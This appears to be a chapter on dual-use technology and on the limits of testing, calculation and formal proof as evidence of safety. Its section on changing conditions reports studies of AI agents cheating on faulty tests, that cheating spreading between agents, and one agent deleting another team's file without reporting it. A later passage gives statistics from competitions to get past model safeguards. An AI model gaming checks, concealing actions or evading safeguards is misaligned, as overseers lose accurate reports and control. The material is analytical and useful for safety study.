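Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar with hacking before it released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

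Moonshot measured the effect by having the model attack real programs with known flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The new training without the cuts raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5 points, a sixth of that gain. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails at one target can often move on to another.

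Filtering may have worked less well for Moonshot because the company started filtering late. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the new model began with whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than dangerous biology overlaps with history or law. Breaking a program and repairing it both require understanding how it works and where it might go wrong.

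### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found one of the flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model, in a search that OpenAI paid for. A team at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws some weeks later using models from Google and OpenAI.

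A description of such a flaw can help defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. The repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes how such disclosures almost undid weeks of secret preparation. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The security firm Chainguard then released the repaired software early. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the work on the language, complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

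Leaving the flaws alone would not have been safer. The developers had known about one of them since a security review in 2024, but they could not agree on how to fix it, partly because nobody had shown that it could let an attacker in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that it arose only when a request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. But two teams using AI models found it within weeks of each other, and one of them, Calif, used only generally available models. Criminals could therefore have found it too, and they may already have been trying. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, although the company could not tell whether it would have worked.

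If an ability can be used both to protect and to harm, it matters which it helps more. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect harm to have the advantage as AI becomes more powerful. They think near-perfect safety takes very fine control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard every time, while almost any careless use of great power will do damage.

Software fits this only in part. Breaking into a server also takes precision, and a correct repair permanently closes the hole on every machine that installs it. Nobody can update human bodies against a new disease that quickly, which makes finding weaknesses easier to justify in software than in biology. But defenders have to get the repair right and then get people to install it. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) describes the October flaws in PHP as "widely exploited".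 *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October repair was incomplete.

### What remains when separation fails

A tool's useful and dangerous properties can't be separated when the useful and harmful acts differ only in target or motive, as with cutting flesh, recognising a poison or finding a flaw in a program. If the harm comes from a replaceable ingredient, people can remove the danger by replacing it and keep the tool useful. When the harm requires much more of something than the useful purpose does, people can separate the products but often not the factories or skills behind them.

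Even when people cannot change a technology, they can restrict access to it. Nuclear plants, for example, supply electricity to people who have no access to the reactor. Similarly, some AI companies keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model online. This lets the companies watch for misuse and cut off customers, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But keeping the weights private also prevents outsiders from examining or adapting the model, and leaves them dependent on the company to keep offering it. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that nobody else looks at.

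Restricting access also works badly once knowledge has spread. The National Research Council committee thought it futile to expect governments to lock up biotechnology as they do nuclear material, because scientists around the world were publishing in more than 10,000 life-science journals. Even so, China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It makes sense to treat the flaw-finding tools more lightly, since they have many honest uses.

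Another option is to choose the users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous biology out of a private model, then let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The main weakness of filtering would then become an advantage, because the virologist could get the knowledge back. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise its security tools for defenders who could not otherwise afford them. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and may decide wrongly or too slowly. In 1870 France required a licence to make explosives, and according to Changing Lanes, the paperwork for dynamite was still unfinished when the war with Prussia began.

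Limits on quantity work if honest users need less than dangerous ones. Britain has restricted pack sizes of paracetamol, a common painkiller, since 1998, and deaths from overdoses fell substantially afterwards. Someone with a headache needs only a couple of tablets, so the limit barely affects most buyers. Limits work much less well for fertiliser, because an ordinary farm may need more of it than a bomber does.

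When dangerous information will come out anyway, only the timing can still be controlled. The PHP developers tried to give everybody the repair before attackers learned of the flaws. Moonshot's policy also depends on timing. The company aims not to publish weights that are better at hacking than every model already available. According to Maier, it claims that K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than private models released at least three months earlier. Defenders have therefore had some time to use stronger tools first. But while a flaw stays secret, the people who run the affected servers cannot protect themselves, and a head start helps only those who use it. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the October repair.

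## Can testing and calculation show that a system is safe?

PHP ran on a large share of the world's websites for years before anyone showed that an attacker could exploit the flaws its developers fixed in October 2026. A long record without trouble is still some evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is, as long as the future resembles the past.

### The rule of three

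Suppose a laboratory picks 1,000 kettles at random from a factory, tests them all and finds no dangerous fault. The factory may still make some dangerous kettles. If each kettle has a chance p of a fault, the chance that n kettles in a row are all sound is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the kettles, the bound is 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this test cannot show that.

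For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Aviation regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours, a figure they derived from accident records. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine running nonstop about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 100 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then changed the design to prevent another such failure, the earlier hours would count for less because they came from a different system.

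### Why more testing is not enough

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini asked whether engineers could ever show that complex software meets such targets before people depend on it. They did not think the targets were absurd. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

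Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They first considered an observer who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is T / (T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. Before the observer can give the program an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

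An observer who already has good reason to trust the program will need less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that this prior trust may have to be almost as strong as the confidence required after the test. In one of their examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and the engineers can test it for only 1,000. The observer has to start out 46% confident that the program will last a million hours for a successful test to raise that confidence to 50%.

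Finding and fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

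Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took six programs from an earlier experiment and projected how long it would take to reduce each program's risk of failure during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

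### Good practice and redundancy

Littlewood and Strigini show that even a perfect record for a development method is weaker evidence about the next piece of software than engineers might hope. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the method, n successes out of n projects imply a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even ten known successes would be unusual, because "success" here means meeting a target that may take decades of use to confirm. Some complex products do turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this from years of operation rather than from the way the switches were designed.

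Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the computer use the majority answer. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, two or more versions will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system's chance of failure is about 1 in 93 million per hour. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

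Programs written by separate teams tend to fail together. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two programs gets a random half of the hard inputs wrong and all the others right. Each program fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 4 million. Because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on one in 4,000, a thousand times as often.

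Testing whether such programs fail independently would take too long. Suppose each of three versions fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two or more versions would fail together about 3 times per 10 billion hours. But suppose shared mistakes raise the true rate to once per 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of ending without a joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that their system was more than 300 times as safe as it is.

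The aviation industry's software standard sets no numerical target for software errors and calls for good practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, they had to add a separate safety system. The British approach seems wiser, because it limits how reliable anyone has to assume the software is.

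### What changed in twenty years

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and found that it still held, although computers had become much faster and cheaper. Engineers can now simulate very long tests. For example, 10,000 computers that each simulate 100 hours of flight in an hour would complete 3 billion hours in about four months.

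But then other doubts become more important, because the engineers have to trust both the software that feeds simulated conditions to the program and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right. If nobody thought to simulate a frozen sensor, even 3 billion hours of testing will not show how the program handles one.

Meanwhile, some targets had become stricter. The computer system that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail no more than once in every 10 million times it was needed. For a newer reactor design, the requirement was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on how reliable anyone can show a system to be depends on the system, correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed limit. A shutdown program may be a few lines long, while air traffic control needs a vast network of software.

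When the evidence cannot show that a system meets its target, people can decline to use it, use it with limited confidence, or set a weaker target, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by stretching the technical evidence. This seems right, because an engineer can report that the tests support a rate of one failure per million hours but has no special authority to decide that passengers should accept it.

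### Probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini would now give more attention to the chance that a program has no faults. Careful design and checking are meant to remove every fault, so they are better evidence that a program has none than that it has a particular failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can be fairly confident, though not certain, that a short, simple program has no faults.

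The difference matters most for systems that people use for a long time. If a fleet flies for a billion hours and its software fails at exactly the target rate of once per billion hours, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If engineers are 99% sure that the software is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%. But being 99% sure doesn't show that the first flight meets the target, because imperfect software might fail on the first day.

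The probability that a system is perfect can also help in assessing a backup. In 2010 Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may be perfect. Suppose the main system fails in one emergency out of 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. A perfect backup works even in the hard cases that defeat the main system. Even if a faulty backup always failed along with the main system, both would fail in only one emergency out of a million. This result depends on whether 1% is a fair estimate, and there is little evidence for such estimates. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

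### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use. The same operating system can be much more reliable in one office than in another. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict the failure rate in one place from the rate measured in the other.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the experiment, agents received programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. One OpenAI model cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. The same model cheated in 94% of cases when it could see that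 a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high as 3.6%. A larger sample does not help if the situation then changes. In one part of the experiment, agents in networks of 256 could see their neighbours' code. None of 3,055 agents cheated on one problem, which would suggest a cheating rate of at most about 0.1%. On a different problem, cheating spread among agents using the same model until 30% of them cheated.

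### Measured rates of cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes such measurements for many models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

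The tracker is useful for choosing between models, since the worst one cheated in 62.8% of runs. But even the best rate is no guarantee, because an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The same model never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases, so its clean record on one kind of task did not extend to others.

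Different ways of measuring cheating can give very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of 22 models on hacking exercises, found that 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from a set of such exercises. Part of the gap may exist because the first audit counted only successful attempts, while NIST counted all records. Investigators can also miss cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to look for it and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

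### When somebody chooses the inputs

Statistics from ordinary use are an even weaker guide to whether a system is safe from an attacker. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a trillion. Three billion random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100%. One of the PHP flaws was similar, in that honest visitors would almost never trigger it but an attacker could try to.

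Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to get past AI models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each, yet roughly three-quarters of them never succeeded. The other 1,179 made all 157,308 successful attempts. Some of those who never succeeded may have tried only a few times, but an average success rate is still a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

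### How much is a tiny calculated risk worth?

When tests cannot show that a disaster is rare enough, people often calculate its probability from theory, but the calculation may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for this possibility.

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really estimated P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of disaster overall. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the disaster can happen in two ways:

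- The argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway, with probability P(X|A) × P(A).
- The argument is unsound and the disaster happens, with probability P(X|not A) × P(not A).

These cannot both happen, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Ord and colleagues' example uses the same numbers as the calculation for Hansson's unsinkable ship: a reported risk of one in a billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

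A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some flaws are errors in arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. A model can also leave something out, even when the arithmetic is right. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had ignored reactions in lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The background theory can be wrong too, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal that.

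If a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, but hardly any lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. With an estimate of 30%, a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would be only about two in a billion. A flawed argument that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. Dropping a pencil is harmless even if someone's proof that it won't destroy the world is flawed. The formula is therefore most useful for finding out what one has to believe to accept a reported risk.

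### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about whether a court should stop such experiments. Another fear was that the collisions might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

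Nobody could use trial and error to find out whether the RHIC particle collider would cause a disaster, but roughly similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* combined this evidence with theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets would not form.

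But the cosmic-ray argument has a gap. Anything created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon keeps moving fast and might pass through without doing damage, whereas the debris from two beams meeting head-on in a collider can be much slower. Another group of physicists considered cosmic rays that hit each other in empty space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and eventually destroy those stars. The physicists used the number of stars that explode to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

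In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw that the experts had missed in the argument from the Earth's survival. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because nobody is left to observe the opposite. They would therefore see the same thing whether such disasters were impossible or very common elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. This supports Ord and colleagues' warning that expert safety arguments contain errors, but it also shows that such an error need not mean the danger is real.

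The European laboratory CERN faced the same fears about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that microscopic black holes presented "no conceivable danger". In the formula, calling a disaster impossible means setting P(X|A) to zero. The risk is then P(X|not A) × P(not A), which is above zero unless the argument is certain to be sound or the disaster could not happen even if the argument were unsound.

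Ord and colleagues worked out what someone would have to believe to accept the risk of running the LHC. The end of the world would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, their figure for the population at the time. If society is willing to accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, which is already generous for a physics experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this claim needed its own argument, and that the safety report should not settle the matter. Many physicists would reply that the actual chance is far below 0.15%, because nothing in known physics suggests such a disaster. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about physics in general rather than the calculation in the report.

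CERN went ahead, and the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010. Its 16 years without disaster add almost nothing to the case for safety. The rule of three only puts the risk below about 19% a year, at 95% confidence, and anyone still alive to count the years would see a record without disaster however high the risk was.

### Can anything remove the doubt?

Any safety argument may be flawed, and so may any argument that it is sound. Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments can reduce this doubt but never eliminate it. In their example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Suppose a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the doubt adds only one in a billion to the risk,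 for a total of about two in a billion.

A study of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach, with each argument covering cases in which the one before it fails. They first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once, as several theories predict. If it did not, it should also keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence against the danger. Even if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense. Astronomers can see that such stars have lasted far too long for that.

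Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should believe the reported risk of one in a billion, the combined estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

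Adding safety arguments reduces doubt only to the extent that the arguments are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that two arguments rely on the same mistaken assumption, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system fails if they do. This alone adds 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the risk, and further arguments that rely on the same assumption won't reduce it.

### Lifeboats and shared causes

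Physical barriers can share a weakness in the same way. Hansson, who wants lifeboats even on an unsinkable ship, finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible errors. Ord and colleagues' formula makes a rough correction, using an estimate of error from outside the calculation. On either view, lifeboats are valuable because they can save people even if the engineers have misunderstood the hull.

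The *Titanic*'s watertight compartments show why it is dangerous to assume that failures are independent. Suppose that in a collision each of the sixteen compartments had a 1 in 100 chance of flooding, independently of the others. The chance that five or more would flood, enough to sink the ship, would be about 1 in 2.5 million. But an iceberg can scrape along the side and open five or more neighbouring compartments at once. If one collision in 1,000 does this, the ship sinks about 2,500 times as often as calculated.

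Adding more barriers of the same kind soon stops helping. Each barrier in the table is assumed to fail in 1 emergency out of 100. In the last column, a shared cause also disables every barrier at once in 1 emergency out of 10,000.

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
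| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

With four barriers, the system fails 10,000 times as often as it would if the barriers failed independently. Adding a fifth barrier would make almost no difference, while halving the probability of the shared cause would nearly halve the risk. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators. Adding more generators in the same basements would not have helped, but putting a few on higher ground might have.

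Lifeboats are a better addition to a ship than a seventeenth watertight compartment, because an iceberg that opens the hull usually leaves them intact. But lifeboats can still fail along with the ship. If the ship leans too far to one side, the crew may be unable to launch half the boats, and a storm violent enough to sink the ship can swamp the boats too.

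## Can a mathematical proof guarantee safety?

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a program could meet, while even 3 billion hours of testing cover only some of them. In formal verification, engineers describe a system exactly, write down what it must or must not do, and prove that the system as described always complies. A computer usually checks the proof line by line.

*seL4*, a paper about the small operating-system kernel of that name, illustrates the difference with a program that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. A tester who tries 4 and 2, then 8 and 16, has run every line without finding a fault, but the program fails on 0 and −1 because it tries to divide by zero. A careful tester would catch this error, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having tried every bad input.

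### A lift that never moves with its doors open

Suppose engineers want to prove that a lift never moves with its doors open. They start with a model, which is an exact description of the lift. In this model the doors are open or closed, the motor is on or off, and the controller can take four actions.

| Action | When the controller may take it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the doors | Only while the motor is off | Doors open, motor off |
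| Close the doors | At any time | Doors closed |
| Start the motor | Only while the doors are closed | Doors closed, motor on |
| Stop the motor | At any time | Motor off |

Next they write the specification, which is that the doors are never open while the motor is on. The lift starts with its doors open and its motor off, which satisfies the specification. Every action in the table ends with the doors closed or the motor off, so no action can break the specification. The lift therefore satisfies it after any number of actions. Mathematicians call this a proof by induction.

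If a programmer forgets the condition in the first row, the doors can open while the motor is running. The proof then fails at that row, so the engineers can see where the mistake is. A tester who never pressed the door button between floors would miss it.

A real controller, however, relies on a sensor to detect whether the doors are closed, and the model assumes that the sensor is always right. If dirt jams the sensor so that it always reports closed doors, the controller will start the motor while people are still stepping in. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a lift with a working sensor.

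The engineers can add the sensor to the model and include the possibility that it fails, but then they can no longer prove that the lift is safe. They might fit a second sensor and let the motor start only when both indicate that the doors are closed. This lift is provably safe as long as at least one sensor works, but water in the shaft could disable both.

The specification also has gaps. It covers the motor, but passengers' safety depends on whether the lift moves. If the brake is worn, the lift can slide away from the floor with its motor off and its doors open. A lift that shuts its doors and never opens them again also satisfies the specification.

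### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls everything else on the computer, so a single fault in it can do almost any kind of damage. In 2009 the developers of the seL4 kernel completed a proof that its code always does what its specification describes. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or freezes, and an attacker cannot make it run foreign code.

The seL4 proof took a lot of work for a small program. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of code and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the invention of new tools. Work has continued since, and in August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that, on AArch64, the type of processor in most phones, the kernel stops an application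 from learning information without authorisation.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the processor works as the developers' model predicts, that a few hundred lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no other device in the computer overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing, so an application might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The developers acknowledge this gap and warn that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory even when the code has been proved correct.

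Writing down the assumptions is useful in itself, because an inspector can concentrate on a short list instead of searching thousands of lines of code for any possible mistake. There is also evidence that proofs eliminate the faults they are meant to eliminate. The seL4 project cites a study of compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a processor can run. Researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for cases in which CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, produced wrong instructions. As of early 2011, CompCert's newest version was the only compiler they had tested that had no such errors they could find.

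### Bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even if some of them crash. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three such systems, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

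Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. In one system, a server that crashed while saving a snapshot could lose data. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could accept a program as proved when the prover had crashed.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and unverified systems do have bugs in them. The proofs had therefore worked, and the remaining bugs were in their assumptions. The researchers also built a tool to test those assumptions, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing and proof work well together because testers can concentrate on the assumptions.

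### What changes when proof becomes cheap?

For decades, few companies could afford work like that on seL4. AI has changed this within about a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

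Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic turned the tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs would finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. The work took a few weeks.

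OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust the result, because a small program checks each proof. Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, explained in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker will reject any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

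The formal verification of the 123 libraries covers only what the test programs do, so a function that no test calls could still crash. A library could also return a wrong answer without crashing. The model assumes that the program does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor that works properly. Most computers that run these libraries have other processors, and the proofs do not directly cover the versions compiled for them. The seL4 proof established much more about its code, so comparing a few weeks with 25 person-years exaggerates the saving in work, though the saving is still very large.

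In November 2026, Google researchers proved stronger properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that Signal's unmodified code protects messages in specific ways. For example, an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proof covers the instructions that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust a compiler. But it still depends on people getting about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description right. The checker can confirm that the proof follows from those lines, but not that they match a real processor or what users mean by privacy.

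Proof is therefore no longer the slowest part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but others have reached a similar view. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but still isn't reassured to hear that somebody has verified a system, because people mean so many different things by "verified".

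In one part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal specification of the language. The proof did not establish that the specification matches the Python people actually use, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

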